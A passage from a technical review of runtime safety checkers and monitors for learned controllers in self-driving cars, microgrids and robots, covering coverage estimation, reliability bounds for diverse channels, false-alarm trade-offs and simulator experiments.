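After retraining, the controller fails less than half as often, yet the car has more accidents. The checker is unchanged, but its coverage fell because retraining removed mainly the failures it was good at stopping. An engineer who still assumed the old coverage of 80% would predict 0.8 accidents per 1,000 hours, about a third of the true number.

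Ordinary development could easily cause such a shift. The checker's log contains the jumps it rejected but not the drifts it passed, so a team that retrains on that log will mostly remove failures that were already harmless. In this example, one drift (type B) causes as many accidents as 16 jumps (type A), so the team would have to remove 16 jumps to offset each extra drift. Terrosi and colleagues observed the effect in a driving simulation.

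### Coverage as an average

Popov and Strigini (2010) work out the general case in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*. They wrote it partly because engineers accepted checkers with much less scrutiny than designs that run several versions of a program and compare the answers. Engineers distrusted those designs because experiments had shown that separately written versions often fail on the same inputs, but the same problem affects checkers.

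For any particular input and wrong output, a given checker either detects the error or doesn't. Its coverage, the percentage of errors it detects, is an average over many such pairs, weighted by how often each input occurs in use and how often the primary program responds to it with each wrong output. Coverage therefore depends on the primary program as well as the checker.

The paper's example is a program that calculates sin(x) for x between 0 and 2, with an error of up to 5%. The checker raises an alarm if the answer is above 1 or noticeably above x, because a correct sine is neither. If a bug makes the program return 0.5 when x is 0.2 and the right answer is about 0.2, the checker always detects it, so its coverage for that bug is 100%. Its coverage is 0% for a bug that makes the program return 0.5 when x is 1.5 and the right answer is almost 1, because 0.5 is below both limits.

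Testing the checker under each set of conditions and averaging the results does not solve the problem. Suppose 90% of a car's steering decisions happen in ordinary light and 10% in low sun. The controller fails on 1 decision in 10,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 100 in low sun, and the checker's coverage is 90% in ordinary light and 30% in low sun. Weighted by how common the conditions are, the average coverage is 84%. In a million decisions the controller fails 1,090 times, so the formula gives 174 undetected failures. The true number is 709, because 1,000 of the failures happen in low sun, where the checker misses 70% of them.

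Popov and Strigini prove that the gap is exactly a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

P(undetected failure) = P(failure) × (1 − average coverage) − cov(difficulty, coverage)

Difficulty is the primary's chance of failing in a given situation. Here coverage is low where difficulty is high, so the covariance is negative and subtracting it raises the result. If the checker instead had 30% coverage in ordinary light and 90% in low sun, the formula without the covariance would predict 698 undetected failures, but the true number would be 163. An engineer who ignores the covariance cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

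This result doesn't require the primary and the checker to fail independently, which is its main strength. But calculating a number from it requires the frequencies of the inputs and of the wrong outputs, which are rarely known for a new system.

In this model, according to Popov and Strigini, a change to the primary is certain to help only if it corrects some of its failures without making it fail where it used to be right. The primary's remaining wrong outputs must also stay the same, because the checker might miss a new one. Correcting one line of code might meet these conditions, but retraining a neural network can adjust millions of numbers at once, and it would be very hard to show that none of the changes had created a new failure.

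Because dangerous failures are rare, engineers often measure coverage by causing faults on purpose (fault injection). Popov and Strigini think this works well for computer faults due to cosmic rays. A stronger test beam with the same mix of radiation produces the same kinds of fault more often, so the measured coverage should carry over to normal use, unless the beam is so strong that a new fault strikes before the system has dealt with the last one. No such physical argument connects invented software bugs with real ones. In principle, coverage in service could be anything from 0 to 100% whatever the experiment found, and the experiment could even rank several products in the wrong order. Adding noise to a learned controller's commands is much closer to the software case, since the noise need not resemble the mistakes that the network makes on the road.

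Popov and Strigini still recommend fault injection for debugging, and they ask researchers to compare its estimates with later results in service. For a car with a learned controller, the safest conclusion is that of Terrosi and colleagues, who recommend testing the controller and the checker together for long enough to support the claimed accident rate. This loses the saving in testing that made the formula attractive.

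Using the lowest coverage for any kind of failure takes less work but is more pessimistic. In the example of jumps and drifts, the lowest coverage is 20%, so a controller with 4 dangerous failures per 1,000 hours causes at most 3.2 accidents in that time, regardless of how many failures are of each type. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses a similar idea for safety certificates, with one limit on the probability of failure that must hold for every controller in a specified class. In the driving example, the danger is a type C failure that appears after retraining and that nobody has tested.

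### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Another approach replaces coverage with a quantity that doesn't depend on the controller. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, do this for a complex channel, A, and a channel, B, that is simple enough to be "possibly perfect". B is perfect if it never has a safety-critical failure, however long it runs.

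The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody claimed it was free of faults. It was required to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system works alongside it, and either one can shut down the reactor.

If channels A and B each failed once in 1,000 demands, they would fail together more often than once in a million, because some demands are harder than others and a demand that A fails on is more likely than most to make B fail too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has any dangerous flaw at all. Their proof, which takes three steps, uses pA for the probability that A fails on a demand and pB for the probability that B is imperfect.

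1. The system is safe if A works or if B is perfect, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect), which equals pA × pB.

The multiplication is valid because whether B contains a flaw does not depend on the demand. Knowing that B is flawed therefore doesn't help predict whether A will fail on a particular demand. B's failure on that demand would be evidence that A will fail too, because it would suggest that the demand was difficult.

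The independence holds only when pA and pB are known numbers. Assessors have to estimate them, and their doubts about the two channels may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have been careful or careless. Careful work would give a pA of 0.0002 and a pB of 0.002, and careless work would give 0.0018 and 0.018. The product of the averages, 0.001 and 0.01, is 10 in a million, but the average of the two products is 16.4 in a million. Multiplying the averages therefore makes the system look safer than it is.

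Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to move the shared doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault that affects both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that such a fault always causes the system to fail. The bound becomes approximately

P(system failure) ≤ C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessors' estimates.

| Term | What could support it | Values that Littlewood and Rushby find plausible |
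|---|---|---|
| PA, failure of the complex channel | Random tests that match real use, with a reliable way to judge each result | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 with a great deal of testing |
| PB, imperfection of the simple channel | A very simple design, formal proofs, and tests without a single failure | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| C, a fault common to both | Analysis of shared parts and of the safety requirements | 1 in 100,000 |

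With 1 in 1,000 for PA and 1 in 100 for PB, the bound is 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If both estimates improve to 1 in 10,000, their product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the bound is still about 1 in 100,000. Past a certain point, improving the channels barely lowers the bound, and the effort should go into finding faults they share.

The value for PB is the least certain. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities, and a single failure in the final tests would disprove perfection. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* instead uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, though linked beliefs about the two channels are still a difficulty. Later work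 by Littlewood and Povyakalo gives a rule that avoids C. Under this rule, an assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for pB, can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

### Applying the result to an output checker

Littlewood and Rushby also cover a controller that runs continuously while a simple monitor watches it, which is very close to an output checker. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

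M + F × P

where F is the controller's dangerous failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from parts that both use, such as sensors. F × P looks much like the formula at the start of this section, but P stays the same when someone retrains the controller. Engineers would only have to measure F and M again.

If the probability P is 1 in 100, there is a 99% chance that the monitor catches every failure it was built to catch and a 1% chance that it has a flaw, in which case the calculation assumes it catches none of them. This is different from missing one failure in every hundred. Every car with the same software would share the flaw.

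Shared sensor data is the weak point here, as in the braking proof, so M may be the largest term for a learned controller. Suppose the controller fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, and 30% of those failures come from camera software that the monitor also uses. If P is 1 in 100, the bound is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.307 failures per 1,000 hours. The monitor removes about 70% of the failures, and reducing P to zero would only lower the bound to 0.3.

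Even a flawless steering limit misses some drifts. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well the monitored property matches the real danger varies between situations, so it cannot be part of P. The missed drifts must be counted separately, and their number again depends on the controller.

The argument does not show that a monitor model reduces failures. Engineers expect a trained model to be wrong on some inputs, so P is practically 1 and the bound is no lower than the controller's failure rate. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers can only find out how many by measuring it with that particular controller.

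### False alarms

A checker can intervene correctly only when the controller fails, but it can raise a false alarm at any time during normal operation. A checker that tests ten commands a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of checks on safe commands give a false alarm, it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. To reduce that to one every 100 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 3.6 million checks.

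The 36 alarms would probably come in clusters. Successive checks use nearly the same sensor data, so whatever misleads the checker is likely to mislead it several times in a row. If each disturbance lasted two seconds and set off 20 alarms, the driver would notice about two interruptions an hour.

Clusters also undermine the common remedy of waiting for three failed checks in a row before intervening. If false alarms were independent, this rule would reduce them to about one in 28,000 hours. With disturbances that last two seconds, it would prevent no interruptions and would still delay every correct intervention by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

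The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor worked as its designers had specified. They conclude that when false alarms are harmful, assessors need either very strong evidence that the monitor has no flaw that causes them (perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of such a flaw) or tests showing that it would seldom raise them even if it had one.

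### Moving the threshold

Many checkers calculate a score, such as the distance between a command and earlier ones, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose 100 journeys in 100,000 involve a dangerous failure. Suppose also that the highest score on a journey is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is 3 for journeys with a dangerous failure and 0 for the rest.

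| Threshold | Dangerous failures detected | Dangerous failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 2,273 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 4 | 16 | 84 | 3 | 83% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Reducing both requires a score that separates safe journeys from dangerous ones more clearly.

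At a threshold of 3, only one safe journey in about 740 sets off an alarm, but nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false because safe journeys outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. The general rule is

real alarms / false alarms = (p / (1 − p)) × (d / f)

where p is the share of journeys with a dangerous failure, d the share of those that the checker detects, and f the share of safe journeys with a false alarm. If retraining made dangerous failures ten times rarer and changed nothing else, the checker would raise 5 real alarms instead of 50, still alongside 135 false ones. The share of real alarms would fall from 27% to under 4%, so people would have more reason to ignore the alarms just as the controller got better.

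Designers who suppress false alarms can cause a checker to miss real failures. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent computer could produce a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning system discarded it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this rule was meant to avoid false alarms.

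The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm. If a missed failure is 10 times as bad, a threshold of 3 is the best of the four in the table. If it is 100 times as bad, the best threshold is 2, even though more than 96% of the alarms are then false.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the break-even point for monitors that stop and restart attempts by simulated robot arms. The arms ran vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In one set of tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. A monitor that looked for lack of movement detected 88% of the failures, but so late that stopping one saved the equivalent of only about 0.09 resets. A needless stop wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the repeated attempt. In 1,000 attempts, the savings would offset about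 9 false alarms among the 863 successes, or 1%. The monitor actually raised about 63 (7.25%), so it wasted more than it saved.

Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using in these tests only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0 to 3.3%. Such limits would be far too strict for a car, because every failure in the simulations was an attempt that ran out of time, and the calculation counted only time and resets. A checker that prevents deaths is worth using even with many more false alarms per failure.

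Engineers normally set the threshold using recorded runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method that limits the false-alarm rate and guarantees a minimum rate of early detection, both with a stated probability. Earlier methods of this kind limited only false alarms. But such guarantees apply only to new runs that resemble the recorded ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of one trained monitor to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate averaged 26.5% on tasks kept out of its training.

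## Controlled experiments with limits and rule-based monitors

In a simulator, unlike on a real road, researchers can run the same controller through the same traffic with the checker on and off, then count the crashes. They can also measure quantities that probability models have to assume, such as how much a checker's coverage changes when the controller changes. Most of the controllers in these experiments are far worse than anything a manufacturer could sell. Researchers sometimes choose poor controllers deliberately because good ones fail too rarely to give useful counts.

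### Checks written by programmers

*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) describes an early experiment with ordinary software. The researchers hired 24 graduate students to add checks to existing programs for an aerospace application. Each student first wrote checks using only the specification, the document that describes what the program should do, then read the program's code and added more. The researchers ran the modified programs and compared the checks with voting, in which several versions of a program calculate the same answer and the system uses the majority answer.

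The students differed greatly in how well their checks worked. Some checks could have caught an error but were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised false alarms. Adding checks also introduced new faults. But the checks exposed faults that a vote among 28 versions of the program had missed on a million random inputs. Voting compares only final answers, whereas a check inside the program can also test intermediate steps.

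Checks based on the specification alone were less effective than the same checks combined with ones based on the code. This is a problem for learned controllers, because the intermediate values in a neural network have no specified meaning to test. An output checker has to work from the commands and sensor readings, so it resembles the less effective specification-only checks. The differences between students are also a reason for caution about the experiments below, because each tests checkers designed by a single team.

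### Braking rules around a neural network

Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (2019), added a simple checker to neural networks that control a simulated car following another along a motorway. Each network received the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed, and its own car's speed and acceleration, and output one number ranging from full braking to full throttle. The networks learned by imitating the simulator's built-in driver during two hours of driving on dry roads, with no emergency stops.

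The checker, called a safety cage, uses two measures of danger. Time headway is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. Time to collision is the same distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Each measure sets a minimum amount of braking, and the car applies the greatest of the headway minimum, the time-to-collision minimum and the network's own command. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) gives the exact rules.

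| Minimum braking | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 1.6 s | Above 2.5 s |
| Up to 50% | 1.6 s (20%) to 1.0 s (50%) | 2.5 s (0%) to 1.5 s (50%) |
| 50% to 100% | 1.0 s to 0.5 s | 1.5 s to 1.0 s |
| Full | 0.5 s or less | 1.0 s or less |

Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s and are 36 metres apart. The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and that rule requires no braking. But the headway is only 1.2 seconds, which would be dangerous if the car in front braked suddenly, so the headway rule requires 40% braking.

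The formulas imply that the time-to-collision rule requires more braking than the headway rule only when the following car is going more than twice as fast as the car ahead. The lead car in these tests never drove slower than 17 m/s, so the time-to-collision rule could have added braking only when the following car was going faster than 34 m/s. The rule would matter much more at the end of a traffic queue, where the car ahead may be slow or stopped.

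The researchers tuned these thresholds to avoid collisions with as few interventions as possible, so only testing could show whether they were adequate. Unlike the proven braking limit described earlier, the thresholds don't depend on how well the brakes work or how slippery the road is.

The tests used a large network, with three layers of 50 neurons, and a deliberately poor one, with a single layer of 10. Each configuration drove for ten hours on roads that ranged from dry to slippery. The lead car reached up to 40 m/s and braked hard, at 3 to 6 m/s², about once an hour.

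| Network | Cage | Collisions in 10 hours | Commands changed | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | On | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Small | Off | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Small | On | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Small, retrained | On | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

The small network drove well until the lead car made an emergency stop. It would begin to brake, then accelerate into the car ahead once the readings no longer resembled its training data. The cage prevented this by changing 360 commands, which lasted 14.4 seconds in total, or 0.04% of the driving time.

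Six collisions without the cage and none with it is good evidence that the cage helped. The result is weaker evidence of how often the cage would fail, because each run contained only about ten emergency stops. At 95% confidence, ten hours without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to three collisions in ten hours.

Kuutti and colleagues also conclude that the cage doesn't interfere with good driving, since it never changed a command from the large network. But that network's headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, and the cage does nothing above 1.6. The simulator's built-in driver had no collisions either, but its headway fell as low as 1.05 seconds. An active cage would have enforced at least 48% braking at that moment, even if the driver had the situation under control. For the small network, the researchers did not separate interventions that prevented a collision from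 unnecessary ones.

The simulation had one lane and two cars. Real motorways would be a much harder test, because other drivers change lanes. If a third car pulled in 20 metres ahead at the same speed of 30 m/s, the headway would drop to 0.67 seconds and the cage would apply 83% braking. A human driver would normally ease off and let the gap grow, which is safer if a lorry is close behind.

### When a better controller makes the car less safe

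The cage was protecting against one obvious mistake. In the probability models, a checker's coverage can fall once training has removed such mistakes. Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this actually happens.

The experiment used a neural network trained to drive in a simulated town, with copies saved at five stages of its training. A separate monitor used no machine learning and stayed the same throughout. It read a lidar, a laser scanner that the network did not use, and compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object. If the car was too close to an object to stop in time, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

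Each of the five networks drove 2,400 scenarios. The researchers took 150 starting points, gave each a route through 15 randomly chosen places, and combined every route with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default level had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other three levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

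The researchers recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed the same actions with it on. The monitor could raise alerts at any time, but it could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm. Simply repeating each trip with the monitor on would have given misleading results, because a false alarm could change the rest of the trip. For example, if a false alarm slowed the car in the first minute, the car might reach the next junction a few seconds late and never meet the van it would have hit. The monitor would then appear to have prevented a crash that it never detected.

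The clearest comparison is between the second and fifth stages of training. The crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without monitor, stage 2 → 5 | Coverage, stage 2 → 5 | Crashes with monitor, stage 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
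| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the later network had 26% to 42% fewer crashes than the earlier one, but with the monitor it had more at every level of traffic, and the average rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured at stage 2 still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% too low.

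The increase under default traffic is small enough that rounding in the published figures could explain it. With twice as many vehicles, the increase is 18%, which is too large to come from rounding.

The comparison also depends on which stages are compared. Averaged over traffic levels, the crash rates with the monitor were 0.256, 0.154, 0.217, 0.206 and 0.174 at stages 1 to 5. Stage 5 had a lower crash rate than every stage except stage 2, whose mistakes the monitor happened to handle well. A comparison of only stages 4 and 5 would therefore show the whole car improving. The fall in coverage is more consistent, because stage 5 had the lowest coverage at every level of traffic.

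Even at its best, the monitor failed to prevent about a quarter of the crashes, although it had its own sensor. The coverage figure combines crashes in which the monitor never detected the obstacle with crashes in which it braked too late, so it doesn't show whether better detection or earlier braking would have helped more. The proved monitor of Prebet and colleagues did better, but on a simpler road and only from states in which a crash was avoidable.

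Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their best network still crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. All five networks came from the same course of training, so another might have produced a different pattern. The researchers counted every crash equally, although hitting a fence at 10 km/h is much less serious than hitting pedestrians at 50 km/h.

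The most important limitation is that the experiment only logged false alarms, so they had no effect on the car. The monitor raised a false alarm on 0.4% to 1.0% of its checks during safe driving. At ten checks a second, that is an average of one every 10 to 25 seconds. In traffic, each false alarm could have caused hard braking and a collision from behind. The monitor made every version of the network safer in the experiment, but that result does not account for harm from false alarms.

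### Training with a checker active

A real car cannot crash thousands of times during training, as a simulated one can. An active checker could make training safer, but the controller might come to depend on it. A fault in the checker would then leave the car with no protection.

This could happen in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Suppose the network requests no braking at a headway of 1.2 seconds and the cage applies 40%. The car drops back safely, and the result receives a high reward. If the training software credits that reward to the network's request, the network learns that it does not need to brake. It will then drive well with the cage but crash without it. A penalty for each intervention discourages this, because the network gets more reward by braking before the cage has to.

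Kuutti and colleagues (2021) used the same cage while training new car-following networks by reinforcement learning. The reward was highest at a headway of two seconds, and each intervention by the cage reduced it by 0.1, about a tenth of the maximum for one time step. Training lasted 5,000 drives of up to five minutes each. A large network had 30 collisions during training without the cage and none during training with it. The cage also shortened training, and the reduction was greater when the penalty was applied.

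The researchers then removed the cage and tested each network on 120 drives.

| Network | Cage during training | Drives with a collision, cage off | Shortest headway | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | No | 0 of 120 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
| Large | Yes | 0 of 120 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
| Small | No | 120 of 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Small | Yes | 0 of 120 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

For the large network, the cage made little difference to the final result. The paper's conclusion cites the longer headway as a sign of safer driving, but the network trained with the cage came closer to the car ahead in metres. Each figure describes only the worst moment in ten hours, so neither is strong evidence.

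Training with the cage made a very large difference to the small network. Kuutti and colleagues explain that the cage keeps the car out of dangerous situations, so the network spends more of its training on useful ones. They had deliberately given this network poor settings, and better settings might have let it learn without the cage. In a harder test, they trained the lead car to provoke collisions. The small network that had trained with the cage avoided them, although its headway shrank at lower speeds, while the one that had trained without the cage kept crashing.

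These networks did not depend on the cage, but both had lost reward each time the cage intervened. The researchers also trained a large network with the cage but without this penalty, the version most likely to become dependent. It reached the same reward as the others during training, when the cage was active. The published driving tests with the cage off do not include this network, so they do not show whether the penalty prevented dependence.

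Damare, Roy and colleagues used a much larger penalty in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, where they trained a neural network to control voltage in a microgrid. The network earned 100 points for keeping the voltage close to its target and lost 1,000 for any command that would make the checker switch to a backup controller. It could therefore never gain by relying on the backup to correct a risky command.

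A controller can also be trained on its checker's log. In the 2019 car-following study, Kuutti and colleagues added the cage's interventions to the small network's training data, as examples of what it should have done. After retraining, the cage changed 198 commands in ten hours, down from 360, and the shortest headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds. This method takes much less work than having human drivers label every mistake, but the log contains only mistakes that the cage can detect.

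Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a monitor's alerts would reduce its coverage even further. The earlier example of jumps and drifts suggests that it would. The question can't be answered from the car-following studies, because neither the cage-trained nor the retrained networks had any collisions in the tests, so there were no remaining failures on which to measure the cage's coverage.

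### Switching to a backup controller

The safety cage changes one command at a time. A Simplex design instead switches to a simpler controller, so its designer also has to decide when to switch back. Alternating too quickly between the two controllers can make the machine unstable, even though each works well alone.

Damare and colleagues tested a Simplex design on a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network that can run on its own or connected to the main grid. Their neural network controlled the voltage from a solar installation. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in load.

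At each step, the checker predicts the safety margin that would remain after the network's command and subtracts the largest possible error in that prediction. If nothing is left, the backup takes over. Control returns to the network only when the margin is large enough to last for several steps at its current rate of change. For example, if the margin is changing by 0.01 per step and the designer wants it to last ten steps, it must be at least 0.1. The proof of safety covers the switch to the backup, while the rule for switching back only has to prevent rapid alternation between the two.

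The microgrid design also incorporates Neural Simplex, an earlier architecture that retrains the neural controller while the backup is in charge. In an ordinary Simplex design, the same network that gave the bad command later regains control, so it may repeat the mistake. Retraining could prevent that. It also changes the primary controller while the machine is running, which could invalidate a measured coverage figure but not the safety proof.

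According to Damare and colleagues, the checker kept the microgrid safe even during adversarial attacks on the neural controller, and it did not switch to the backup too readily. But limits do not stop harmful commands that stay within them. The tests used an industry-standard simulator instead of real equipment, and covered at most three energy sources. Any battery only charged or only discharged during a run, because the method did not yet handle switching between the two.

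*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* reports tests on physical machines. A neural network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, while a monitor combined the angles and speeds into a single index of instability. A simple backup controller could recover from any state with an index below 1. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the index rose, and the backup took over and steadied the pendulum. The network regained control once the index fell below 0.1. The gap between 1 and 0.1 kept the two controllers from switching back and forth rapidly.

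The pendulum's monitor, unlike the microgrid's, tests the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle move the pendulum beyond recovery before the next test. The researchers acknowledge this but report that it never happened in extensive experiments. They left out the prediction partly because computing time was short and partly because their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. When they varied the pendulum's physical properties by 5% in simulation, every state they sampled at the edge of that estimate was still recoverable.

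Their second machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used lidar distances to define three zones around the rover. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 m/s when one was in the middle zone. When an obstacle was in the inner zone, the monitor stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

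In one test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds, not counting the time the rover took to brake. In another, they made the controller command nearly top speed, about 3 m/s, towards a wall, and the zones slowed the rover in time. When they doubled the network's speed commands, the rover finished the course under the speed limits without an emergency stop.

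Under normal conditions, the two speed limits had no effect because the network never requested more than 1 m/s. The researchers had to make the side zones smaller than the front ones because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger side zones would have repeatedly stopped the rover for walls it was not going to hit. They set the distances by experiment, partly because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor, so the same settings might not work on another surface.

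These tests show that the design can run on real machines with ordinary sensors. They don't show how many accidents it prevents, because the paper describes individual runs and doesn't give failure rates with and without the monitor. Three of the seven researchers have financial ties to the company whose software isolates the neural network from the safety functions.

### Commands that arrive late

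A correct command can be dangerous if it arrives too late, because the machine's state has changed by then. Neural networks often run on computers designed to be fast on average, with no guaranteed maximum delay.

The pendulum's controller must produce a command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the time from reading the state to receiving the network's answer ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest case barely met the deadline. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the monitor therefore checks whether a new command has arrived as well as whether the pendulum is stable. If the network misses its deadline, the backup can take over.

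In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to the software that plans a self-driving car's path. Their checker runs on a separate computer with its own clock. If too much time passes without a new plan, the checker reports a fault, whether the planner has crashed, frozen or taken too long. The researchers cite a benchmark of 100 milliseconds for a self-driving car's response, compared with 700 to 1,500 milliseconds for a human driver.

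When a plan arrives, the checker tests whether the car could follow it. It limits acceleration, the sharpness of each turn, how quickly that sharpness changes and how fast the car rotates. The limit on sharpness is based on the wheels' maximum steering angle and does not fall with speed, so at high speed it allows turns far too sharp for the tyres. The checker includes sideways acceleration in a score for comparing plans, but the published rules set no separate limit on it. The prototype also doesn't check for obstacles.

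The experiment mainly measured whether the checker could meet a deadline. On a small processor designed for cars, the checker took 1.10 milliseconds per plan on average and 1.20 at worst. A desktop computer was much faster on average, at 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest check took 1.53, almost nine times its average. The car processor is the better choice for a safety check because the designer has to allow for the worst case. Its times also varied little in three further runs of 10,000 plans each.

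Moller and colleagues inserted artificial gaps between some recorded plans. The checker detected the gaps and logged warnings, but took no further action because the prototype had no fallback. Messages between the two computers sometimes took longer when traffic on the connection was heavy. The researchers will have to control those delays before they add emergency braking, because the checker cannot distinguish a late message from a stopped planner and could make a car brake hard when its planner was working correctly.

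## Experiments that compare outputs with past data

A history check uses a record of earlier commands instead of a rule based on physics, which makes it attractive for machines that no short formula can describe. Engineers use these checks to find out whether a command is unlike earlier commands in similar conditions, whether it differs abruptly from the commands just before it, and whether the whole distribution of commands has shifted. Each question needs its own test, and one test may immediately catch a fault that the others miss indefinitely.

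Suppose a learned controller sets a cooling-water valve once a minute. In the records, the valve is 40% open on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The simplest test rejects any setting more than three standard deviations from the mean, so it accepts everything from 28% to 52%. If the settings follow a normal distribution, about one good setting in 370 fails. A setting of 50% always passes, although whether it should pass depends on the weather, the valve's position a minute ago and whether the settings have been rising slowly all day.

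### Commands that are unusual for the conditions

To take the weather into account, the checker can measure the distance to the nearest recorded pair of state and command.

1. Engineers store pairs from past operation, such as the outdoor temperature and the valve setting at that moment.
2. They divide each quantity by its usual spread, so that degrees and percentage points count equally.
3. For each new command, the checker calculates the distance from the new pair to the closest stored one.
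4. It rejects the command if that distance exceeds a threshold, which the engineers choose so that few good commands from a separate recording would fail.

Suppose the usual spread is 5°C for the temperature and 4 percentage points for the valve, and the record includes a valve setting of 40% at 20°C and one of 49% at 28°C. With differences divided by the usual spread, a command of 50% at 28°C is 0.25 from the nearest recorded pair. The same command at 20°C is 1.6 from the nearest pair, so a checker with a threshold of 1 accepts the command at 28°C and rejects it at 20°C.

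Suppose the temperature reaches 36°C, hotter than any day in the record, and the controller correctly opens the valve to 58%. The distance is 2.8, so the checker rejects the command. A large distance shows that a situation is unfamiliar, but the command may still be right.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether robot failures can be detected by comparing the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs. In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, their controller succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of other sizes and shapes. With the unfamiliar boxes, three tests of how closely the observations resembled the earlier ones caught every failure but also raised a false alarm on every success. The tests detected that the boxes were new but did not predict whether the robots would manage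 to close them. In another task, pushing a T-shaped block, a test of the same kind worked well because unfamiliar situations usually led to failure.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a nearest-neighbour check on the internal values of several robot controllers. Its score was the chance that a failed run looked more unusual than a successful one over the first quarter of each run, so guessing would score 50%. For one controller, the score was 72.1% on tasks in the record and 42.0% on tasks outside it. Of the other three controllers tested on both kinds of task, two also scored lower on tasks outside the record and one scored higher.

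Both experiments compared observations or internal values instead of pairs of state and command, so they test only part of the method. But adding the command to the comparison cannot shorten any distance, so the new boxes would still have looked unfamiliar.

### Commands that break with the recent past

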